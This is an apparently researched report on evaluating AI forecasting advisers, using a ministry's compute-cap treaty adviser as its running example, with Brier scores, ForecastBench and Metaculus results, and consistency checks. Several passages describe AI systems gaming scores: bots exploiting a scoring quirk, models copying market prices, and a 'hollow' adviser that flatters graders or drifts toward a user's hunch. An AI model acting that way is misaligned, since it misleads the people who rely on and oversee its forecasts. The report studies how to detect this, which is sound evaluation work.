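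The ministry should therefore calculate the three parts separately for each subject. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the usual formulas suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and transfer badly to tests that mix topics and time spans. But splitting up the questions leaves fewer in each group, and a small group can make a well-calibrated adviser look poorly calibrated. For example, if 20 events each have an 80% chance, the share that happens will quite often be 70% or 90%.

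Raw scores from different tests can be misleading to compare because the tests may differ in base uncertainty. If only 2% of the events in a test happen, an adviser that always says 2% will score 0.02 without giving any information about which events are more likely. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 set from the forecasting platform Metaculus had the answer yes. A forecaster who said 33% every time would have scored 0.22, so 0.22 is a better baseline for those questions than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

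### AI systems against superforecasters

The best-known public comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The organisers release a new set of questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which they generate from templates and databases of things such as prices and conflicts. The rest are *market questions*, taken from betting and forecasting sites. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people who have repeatedly done well in forecasting tournaments.

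*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with superforecasters, who answered once, in July 2024. At that time, the best models were about as accurate as the median of ordinary people with little or no forecasting experience, and clearly worse than the superforecasters. By October 2025, the best model on the leaderboard scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better).

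In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a noisy test can produce high p-values even when there is a real difference. The institute wrote that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

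The comparison is also indirect, because the newest systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions. On dataset questions, the institute links them through models that answered some of the same questions as each. If an older model was 0.03 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions, and a newer one beats that older model by 0.03 on later questions, the institute treats the newer one as equal to the superforecasters. Any error in one link carries over to the next, and the institute acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable over time.

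Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are easy to check. The human forecasts were two years old. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers, although research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams do better than individuals. Some of the market questions also need little judgment. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster could largely answer from a good climate database.

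An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that developers can now study the question templates, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024. It also estimates that about eight superforecasters worked on each question, half the minimum the company uses for its clients.

The comparison favours the humans in at least one way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results objected that the comparison sets a single AI model against the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. This matters less for systems like Cassi's, which combine several models.

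New human forecasts would settle most of this. The institute announced a new round of superforecasting for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

Metaculus already runs a live contest in which ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer identical questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see any of them. This addresses the complaints about stale human forecasts and forecasters working alone. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the bots' probability for the actual outcome and the professionals' probability for it. A score of zero is a tie, and −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

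| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way, so a modest advantage for either team could have gone unnoticed. Still, the Metaculus and ForecastBench results both indicate that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that settle within months.

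### What a copied price would score

A system that matches the superforecasters may have relied on other people's forecasts. On market questions, the ForecastBench organisers include the current market price in the prompt for models on their main leaderboard. If a bet that pays a dollar trades at 36 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 36%.

Some models largely copy the market prices they are given. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. At the time, it scored better on market questions than any other AI model, including several newer ones.

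The check is to calculate what a forecaster would score by copying the price every time. In August 2026 a pseudonymous author, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, did this for ForecastBench's market questions and published the method and code. These are the results on the Brier Index, where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
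| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price improves the scores of ForecastBench's own models by about 16 points, but they would have done better by copying the price unchanged. These runs go back to 2024 and use simple prompts without news searches, so they understate what a current system could do without the price. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one of them wrote that 36% seemed about right.

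Dominus then tested 527 entries individually. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few of 527 entries will beat the price by luck.

ForecastBench's published method supports the basic calculation. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger confirm that the organisers measure the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score, so a forecast that copies the market price is a natural zero point. But the test behind the headline count was harder than Dominus's description implies. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were given, but the test uses the price on the due date, about ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Against the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored the same or worse, though this count involved no significance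 test. It is also unclear whether all 527 were given a price, since ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without one.

Two forecasters beat the price before the correction: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). Dominus estimates that luck alone would have produced about two such results, but argues that the correction need not apply to these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it already topped the same leaderboard.

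A system's forecasts can score worse than the market price and still contain useful information. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them 90% and 50%, and the adviser gave them 50% and 90%. Each has a Brier score of 0.13, but averaging their forecasts gives 70% for both events, which improves the score to 0.09. So the ministry should also check whether adding the adviser's forecast to an existing one improves it.

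*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) uses 25 rounds of ForecastBench to compare predictions based on the market price alone with predictions based on the price and a model's forecast together. Adding the forecast raised the probability assigned to the true outcome by about 0.1% on average, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, but that figure comes from a single round with 23 forecasters. Vaticinus also develops forecasting systems itself. Entries from outside developers, which can search for evidence, did somewhat better than the standard models, though that result is fragile, according to the study.

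Cassi's system shows how hard it can be to separate borrowed judgment from a system's own. It makes a forecast and compares it with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. A sensible human forecaster would also look at the price, and doing so is a fault only if the buyer thinks it is paying for an independent opinion.

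Few betting sites offer prices on treaty compliance, so the ministry needs other baselines for the adviser. It could use the overall rate at which such events happen, a forecast that nothing will change, and the median of its own analysts' estimates. It should run the adviser with and without the analysts' estimates in the prompt. If the analysts score 0.12 and the adviser scores 0.12 with their estimates but 0.17 without them, the adviser is mostly repeating their opinion, and analysts who rate that advice will probably like it.

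### How rankings reward exaggeration

The Brier score rewards honesty in a forecaster who wants the best average score, but many forecasters want to finish first instead.

Suppose two advisers are tied with one question left, and both know the event has a 70% chance of happening. If both say 70%, they stay tied. If one says 80% instead, its expected Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.21 to 0.22, but it has a 70% chance of winning outright. A vendor competing for a single contract would probably say 80%.

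Contestants also exploit quirks in the scoring. Some Metaculus questions have whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, but the site originally let forecasters put probability on decimals too. Bot makers noticed that they could raise their scores, without knowing any more about the subject, by putting all the probability on whole numbers. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution". People entering forecasts by hand could not easily do the same, and Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

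Even if nobody games the scoring, the top of a long list will include some lucky entries. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below them. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected results like this because, with enough attempts, some system will eventually outscore the superforecasters by chance.

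A vendor can create the same problem privately by running 20 versions of its adviser and showing the ministry only the best record. Choosing the winner on one set of questions and scoring it on another fixes this. Metaculus picks its bot team this way, using only questions that the professionals did not answer. The ministry should make each vendor name one version before the test starts. It should then judge that version by the size of its advantage over the analysts and the uncertainty around that figure, since its rank adds little information.

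Published scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the forecaster. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their 2024 forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the conversion between the Brier score and the index, which depends on the average difficulty of all settled questions. Anyone comparing this year's leaderboard with last year's could mistake such a drop for a loss of skill.

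### What good scores leave open

If the adviser beats both the overall event rate and the analysts' median forecast on several hundred questions that nobody could have answered in advance, the ministry can conclude that the adviser isn't just reciting averages or telling the analysts what they expect. An adviser that only repeated the analysts' expectations would score no better than they do.

A good forecasting record is evidence of judgment only on the kinds of question tested, which are mostly short-term. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years ahead, but the ten-year questions from its first human round will not settle until 2034. By August 2026, 57 of the 90 market questions from that round had settled. A good record on events three months away is weak evidence that a system can predict whether a treaty will survive the decade, because the causes are different and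 small errors have more time to build up.

Accuracy also depends on the subject, and the compute-cap adviser works on a difficult one. Forecasters with excellent general records have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI then did so. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, one in twenty events given a 5% chance will happen, so this case proves little on its own, but Todd's comparison suggests that forecasters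 consistently underestimate AI progress. An adviser with the same bias could do well on export licences and elections and still be badly wrong about how much computing power a state will want.

Ministers also ask questions that no outcome can settle. They may want to know whether an inspection would deter a breach, but they can only observe what happens with the inspection or without it, not both. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at *conditional* questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This lets them measure the effect of the change, but only within the game.

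The Brier score measures only the adviser's probability and ignores its written reasons, so an adviser could reach a sound 30% one way and then write whatever explanation its graders used to like. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, also thinks that hard-to-quantify judgment matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to, because an AI system can base almost every step on historical frequencies and detailed analysis that a person would have no time for. If so, some excellent scores come from very thorough research, which is valuable but may not help in a situation with no useful history.

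Judgment borrowed from other forecasters is likely to fail in those situations too. *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. In its reasoning for one meeting, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Such a system is useful while the market is right. But if the ministry receives a secret report that a state is hiding chips, there will be no price to consult and no published forecasts to average. The ministry won't be able to judge how far to trust the adviser's answer from a record built on other people's estimates.

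## Checking whether related forecasts agree with each other

Suppose an official asks the adviser how likely the state is to exceed the cap by 31 December 2027, and it answers 30%. In a separate session, a colleague asks how likely the state is to stay within the cap until that date, and it answers 80%. Because exactly one of these outcomes will happen, the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. The ministry can find this error as soon as it compares the answers, long before anyone knows what the state will do.

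*Consistency*, also called coherence, means that answers to related questions agree with logic and the rules of probability. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing it where people cannot check the answers themselves, either because the system is better than they are or because nobody knows the truth yet. The test cannot show which of two conflicting answers is wrong, and both may be. But it works on questions that will be resolved in ten years or never, while the Brier score can only be calculated once the outcome is known.

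### The rules

These are the main rules, with answers from the compute-cap adviser that would break them:

| Rule | What must hold | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 30% that the state exceeds the cap by December 2027, 80% that it does not |
| Implication | If A guarantees B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 35% that it exceeds the cap by June 2027, 30% by December 2027 |
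| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 30% that it exceeds the cap, 50% that it opens a new computing site, 35% that it does both |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A if B) | 50% that it opens the site, 50% that it exceeds the cap if it does, 15% that it does both (should be 25%) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 50% that it opens the site, 50% that it exceeds the cap if so and 10% if not, 45% that it exceeds the cap overall (should be 30%) |

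The last two rules are the hardest to satisfy by accident, because checking them means multiplying answers from different sessions. They also cover the "what if" questions that ministers tend to ask.

### Asking linked questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the procedure. They start with ordinary forecasting questions and have a language model write logically related ones. The model also rates how relevant the paired questions are to each other, to avoid combining unrelated topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A further check rejects any group of questions that lacks the intended logical relationship.

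That check matters because a mistake in the questions looks just like a mistake by the adviser. The probabilities given for "Will the state exceed the cap in 2027?" and "Will the state comply with the treaty in 2027?" need not add up to 100%, even though the questions sound like opposites, because a state could stay under the cap and still break the treaty by turning inspectors away. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a language model check their linked questions, then reviewed 50 approved groups of each of three types by hand. They found no errors, though with 50 groups the true error rate for any one type could still be as high as 5.8%.

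The tester then asks each question in a separate session, so that the system cannot see its other answers. When Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put 14 linked questions to the open model GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its contradictions almost vanished, and what remained was about as large as rounding would produce. When they asked the questions one at a time, the contradictions came back. Officials in different departments will ask the adviser one question at a time, so the ministry should test it that way.

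Everything else should stay the same between sessions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends giving the system one role for a whole batch of questions, since if it is told to act as a weather forecaster in one session and a farmer in the next, its forecasts don't clearly have to agree. The ministry should also supply the same documents each time. If the adviser can search the web, it may find new evidence between two questions and have a good reason to change its forecast.

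Some disagreement comes from chance, because many systems give slightly different answers when asked the same question again. The tester can measure this by repeating questions word for word. Using this method, Fluri and colleagues found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large disagreements between reworded versions of a question. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of questions, so chance explained little of its inconsistency.

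### Measuring a contradiction by guaranteed profit

A tester who finds several contradictions needs a common scale for them, and the usual one comes from betting. The tester treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and lets a bettor buy or sell any ticket at that price. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes the bettor a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of forecasts obeys the rules of probability exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews points out that the betting test can therefore catch every contradiction among the answers to the questions asked. A tester who works through a list of rules may miss a contradiction that involves several of them at once, but a search for the best set of bets will find it.

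Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

inconsistency = max over stakes *b* of [ min over outcomes of Σ *bᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ], with Σ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1

Here *pᵢ* is the stated probability of event *i*, *xᵢ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *bᵢ* is the stake, which is negative when the bettor sells. The inner part finds the worst outcome for a given set of bets, and the outer part finds the bets whose worst outcome is best. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves this quickly.

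Their example concerns a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. The probability that it falls between −1 and 1 should be the sum of these, 0.7833, but in another session the model said 0.8167. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one:

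- The purchases cost (0.4000 + 0.3833) / 3 = 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722, leaving the bettor 0.0111 ahead.
- If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the narrow tickets pays the bettor a third, and the bettor owes a third on the wide ticket. These cancel out.
- If it falls anywhere else, none of the tickets pays.

The bettor makes 0.0111 whatever the outcome, which is also the distance to the nearest consistent forecasts. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount removes the contradiction, and no smaller adjustment would. By the same measure, the adviser's 30% and 80% guarantee a bettor a profit of 0.05 per unit staked.

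A plain profit measure treats a ten-point contradiction the same way at any level of probability. Paleka and colleagues wanted contradictions near 0% and 100% to count for more, so they imagine a bettor trading with a market whose payoffs depend on the logarithm of the probability. For an event given probability *p* and its opposite given probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is then

−2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) )

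Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110% instead of 100% and score about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for a failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points but score about 0.057, more than five times as much. The logarithmic measure suits a ministry that worries about unlikely disasters, because the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk of a breach could change its policy, while the difference between 50% and 60% might not.

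Either measure depends on which questions the tester asks. Adding questions can reveal new contradictions but cannot remove old ones, so a low score on a few simple questions means little. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions linking two stocks or several days, the guaranteed profit rose. It also rose when they kept the number of questions the same and tightened the logical links between them.

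### Contradictions in strong systems

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that was already far better than any human. Leela gives each position a score from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's scores before and after these changes. The scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. They also checked whether Leela's evaluation stayed consistent after its own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, it put Black's chance of winning at 68%, recommended a move, and put the chance at zero once Black had played it.

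The worst contradictions were too rare to find easily at random, so the researchers also searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest disagreements, varies them and repeats. When they tested a version of Leela that searched further ahead, differences above 0.75 turned up in 0.09% of the positions this method found, compared with 0.01% of a random sample. Small differences became less common because the algorithm selected for large ones. The ministry could similarly write variations on the questions where the adviser contradicts itself most.

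Leela played better than any human despite its rare blunders. Similarly, an adviser that badly contradicts itself once may still be good overall, but the ministry cannot trust every answer it gives.

The same study tested forecasts from two language models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-3.5-turbo's totals were off by more than 20 points in 52.6% of pairs, compared with 10.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A if B to the probability of B if A. It had large violations in 58.8% of cases, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The percentages for the two rules are not directly comparable, because the score for Bayes' rule includes a square root that makes small contradictions look bigger. But GPT-4's greater improvement on the simpler rule suggests that better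 systems master simple rules first, so harder rules stay useful as tests for longer.

The third test involved decisions that no outcome can clearly prove right or wrong. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made some records better and others worse by changing the number of earlier crimes or the seriousness of the current charge. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it when the record was made worse. We can see that something is wrong there without knowing the right bail policy. The ministry could apply the same check to recommendations. If the adviser recommends an inspection after one suspicious chip shipment, it should not recommend against an inspection after three such shipments.

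### Consistency and accuracy

The ministry wants accurate forecasts, so it needs to know whether more consistent systems are also more accurate. In an early attempt to find out, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning, on ten rules, using questions from forecasting sites and questions written from news articles. Every question had already settled, so they could calculate Brier scores. The table shows the correlation between how badly the models broke each rule and how inaccurate they were. A value near 1 means that the more inconsistent models were also less accurate, and a value near zero means that how badly a model broke the rule had little relation to its accuracy.

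| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
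| *For comparison: errors on a general knowledge exam* | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional probability rule was the best predictor of accuracy on the forecasting-site questions and nearly the best on the others. Negation, the rule most people would think of first, helped predict accuracy on one set of questions but was misleading on the other. As the last row shows, a model's exam errors predicted its forecasting accuracy almost as well as all ten rules together, so much of the correlation may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The study also covered few forecasters, and the researchers left out those that did worse than answering 50% every time.

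Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6. They showed each model the last 60 days of a stock's returns, without naming the company, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, roughly a hundredfold difference. Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order.

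Consistency also separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 models, 101 showed a statistically clear difference in guaranteed profit, compared with 32 for Brier score. A ministry that needs hundreds of settled questions to tell which of two advisers is more accurate could find out which is more consistent in a day. The method also worked for forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can score for accuracy yet.

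This evidence comes from one narrow subject, however, and stock returns have little in common with cabinet decisions. Some of the models may also have been trained on text covering the test period, which could have improved their Brier scores. A model that had memorized every outcome would pass the consistency test too, because forecasts that all match what happened don't contradict each other.

In another recent study, however, the more consistent system was less accurate. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, built 1,000 small artificial worlds in which they could calculate the exact probability of every event from the information given. They asked for the same probability in two ways, as a direct yes-or-no question and as a choice between two options. The two answers differed by an average of 0.06 for the open model Kev and 0.19 for the commercial service Jev. But on the same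 questions, Kev's answers differed from the true probability by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Jev.

They also worked out how much of the error such a gap can reveal. If *p* and *p′* are the two answers and *q* is the true probability, then

average error = |*p* − *p′*| / 2 + distance from *q* to the range between *p* and *p′*

The tester can see only the part of the error that comes from disagreement between answers. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a breach, and the adviser says 60% in one session and 70% in another. Its average error is 55 percentage points. The disagreement accounts for 5 of them, and both answers share the other 50. Across the four systems that Chen and Li tested, disagreement accounted for between 11% and 52% of the average error.

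### How irrelevant details cause contradictions

Andrews and Sarkar also added short personal notes to the questions they gave GPT-OSS-120B. In one note the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, in another that their phone battery was at 70%, and in another that they felt optimistic. In the most leading note, the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the seven notes made the model significantly less consistent. The gut feeling and the optimism had the largest effects, and in the worst cases inconsistency rose about tenfold.

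A system that tries to agree with its user could easily produce this result. If it shifts its answer towards 70% both when asked whether a return will fall within a certain range and when asked whether it will fall outside it, the two answers will add up to more than 100%. This is only one possible explanation, because the researchers did not publish which way the individual answers moved. The ministry can test it by adding the same hunch to a question and its opposite. An adviser that relies on the evidence should give answers that still add up to 100%.

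Even relevant information can make forecasts less consistent. Adding a news headline about the company greatly reduced consistency, and so did adding instructions on how to make the forecast. Adding a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more consistent. These experiments used only one model, the most consistent of the 15, so other models may react differently.

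### Passing without judgment

A consistency test is most likely to expose a grader-pleasing adviser when the graders' preferences conflict. Analysts might reward confident warnings when asking about a breach and confident reassurance when asking about compliance. An adviser trained on both kinds of rating might give a 70% chance of a breach and a 60% chance of compliance, which add up to more than 100%. If the analysts' preferences are compatible, the adviser can satisfy both them and the rules of probability.

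Suppose a hollow adviser is asked about the belligerent state that cannot buy chips, and it gives a 60% chance of a breach when the evidence supports 10%. It still passes the consistency check if it also gives 40% for no breach and somewhat less than 60% for a breach by an earlier date. Its forecasts agree with each other because it has copied a consistent but wrong picture of the world from the analysts.

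An even easier way to pass most of the checks is to answer 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues point out that this satisfies negation and expected evidence, and gives the same answer however the tester words the question. Working through their other rules shows that it passes seven of the ten. It fails both versions of conditional probability, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and it fails the rule that splits "A or B" into two parts. Violations of those three rules also correlated most strongly with accuracy on the news questions. With so few models, that could be a coincidence, but the ministry still has good reason to concentrate on conditional questions, because a forecaster who gives the same answer to every question can satisfy the multiplication rule only by answering 0% or 100%.

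A forecaster can pass consistency checks by being extremely confident as well as by being extremely cautious. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecasts are absurd, but nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, worked out what a contradiction between forecasts can prove about calibration when no outcomes are available. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast falls short of the best available estimate, but it does not by itself show poor calibration. Suppose half of all states breach a treaty. When asked whether a state will breach it, an adviser answers either 0% or 100% and is always right. When asked whether a state will comply, the adviser always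 answers 50%. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, since half of the states do comply, yet the adviser contradicts itself about every state.

A pattern of contradictions across many cases can also prove that an adviser's probabilities are miscalibrated. If the average probabilities for a breach and for compliance add up to 110%, they can't both match how often the events happen. Kato developed a way to calculate the smallest calibration error a set of answers can have, whatever the outcomes. In tests of four systems on two public collections of text, this minimum was between 0.029 and 0.194 in the seven combinations that reached the final stage. The figure is an average over the linked questions, so it can't identify which of them is at fault. A result of zero means only that the test found nothing wrong.

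### Removing contradictions without improving forecasts

Even if better forecasters tend to be more consistent, making a forecaster more consistent may not make it better. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program generated linked questions, collected the model's answers, and replaced them with the consistent set that would earn the most guaranteed profit against the originals. This made the model more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar a year earlier. When they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering, large negation errors fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but its answers to reworded questions agreed slightly less.

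Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more than training for consistency improves accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model for correct and well-calibrated forecasts of news events, but not for consistency. The model's long-term forecasts still became much more consistent.

Yuan and colleagues made the most direct comparison of methods for removing contradictions. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, along with several linked questions for each. They then adjusted the forecasts using each method. Negative numbers in the table are improvements on the original forecasts. The middle column covers probabilities that should add up to 100%, and the last column covers the implication rule.

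| Adjustment | Brier score | Errors in totals | Implication errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |
| Smallest change that makes them consistent | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 given the reasons behind the forecasts | −5.83% | −18% | −2% |
| Model trained by Yuan and colleagues | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
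| Same, without the reasons | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |
| Same, without a penalty for contradictions | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |

The first method removed every contradiction that the researchers measured but made the forecasts worse. An example adapted from theirs shows how. Suppose the adviser gives a 40% chance that the state exceeds the cap by at least 1%, and a 50% chance that it exceeds the cap by at least 5%. Any breach of 5% is also a breach of 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Raising the first to 50%, lowering the second to 40%, or setting both to 45% would fix this, and the rules of probability give no reason to prefer one of these repairs. If the evidence supports 40% and 30%, the first answer was already right, and raising it to 45% or 50% makes it less accurate.

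Setting both to 45% is the smallest change, and it has one advantage. Adding up the squared errors for the two questions gives these totals:

| What happens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No breach of 1% or more | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| A breach of at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| A breach of 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |

Moving contradictory forecasts to the nearest consistent set always lowers the total, whatever happens. This guarantee covers the linked questions together, not each one separately. The gain is often tiny, which fits the 2.79% improvement in the second row of the first table. GPT-5.1's forecasts had no such guarantee, because its instructions let it choose any consistent probabilities, not just the nearest ones. It received the questions, the original numbers and the rules, but none of the evidence behind the numbers.

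Yuan and colleagues trained a model that read the original forecasts for each group of linked questions, along with the written reasons for them, so it could give more weight to a well-supported forecast than to a guess. During training, the model lost points in roughly equal measure for forecasts that were inaccurate when compared with real outcomes, for contradictions, and for straying far from the original numbers.

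The last two rows show which of these features improved accuracy. Without the written reasons, most of the improvement in accuracy disappeared, although the forecasts stayed almost as consistent. Without the penalty for contradictions, accuracy changed only slightly, by an amount well within chance. So the model's forecasts became more accurate mainly because it weighed the reasons and learned from outcomes. The penalty made them more consistent but, as far as this experiment shows, no more accurate. Some of the gain may also come from using more forecasts, since averaging ten answers to the same question did nearly as well on the Brier score (p = 0.21 for the difference).

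A vendor could, perhaps with good intentions, build a step like the first one in the table into its adviser. The ministry would then receive forecasts that never contradict each other, and a consistency test would show only that the extra step works. Before testing, the ministry should ask whether the product adjusts its answers for consistency and, if so, test the unadjusted forecasts. When two of those conflict, an analyst should read the reasons given for each, because at least one set has led to a wrong number and the evidence may show which.

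## Changing the wording and changing the facts

A consistency check compares the answers to different questions, while a paired test asks the same question twice with one thing changed. In the first half of the paired test, called a framing test, the tester changes only the *framing*, which is wording or context that should not change the right answer, and measures how far the answer moves. In the second half, the tester changes a relevant fact and checks that the answer moves in the right direction.

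An adviser can easily pass either half of the test alone. If it gives every state a 30% chance of exceeding the cap, it will never react to flattery or to the order of the options, but its estimate will also stay the same when the facts change. An adviser that reacts to every new sentence will raise its estimate after seeing a photograph of a new computing site, but also after a remark about the official's mood.

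### Running a paired test

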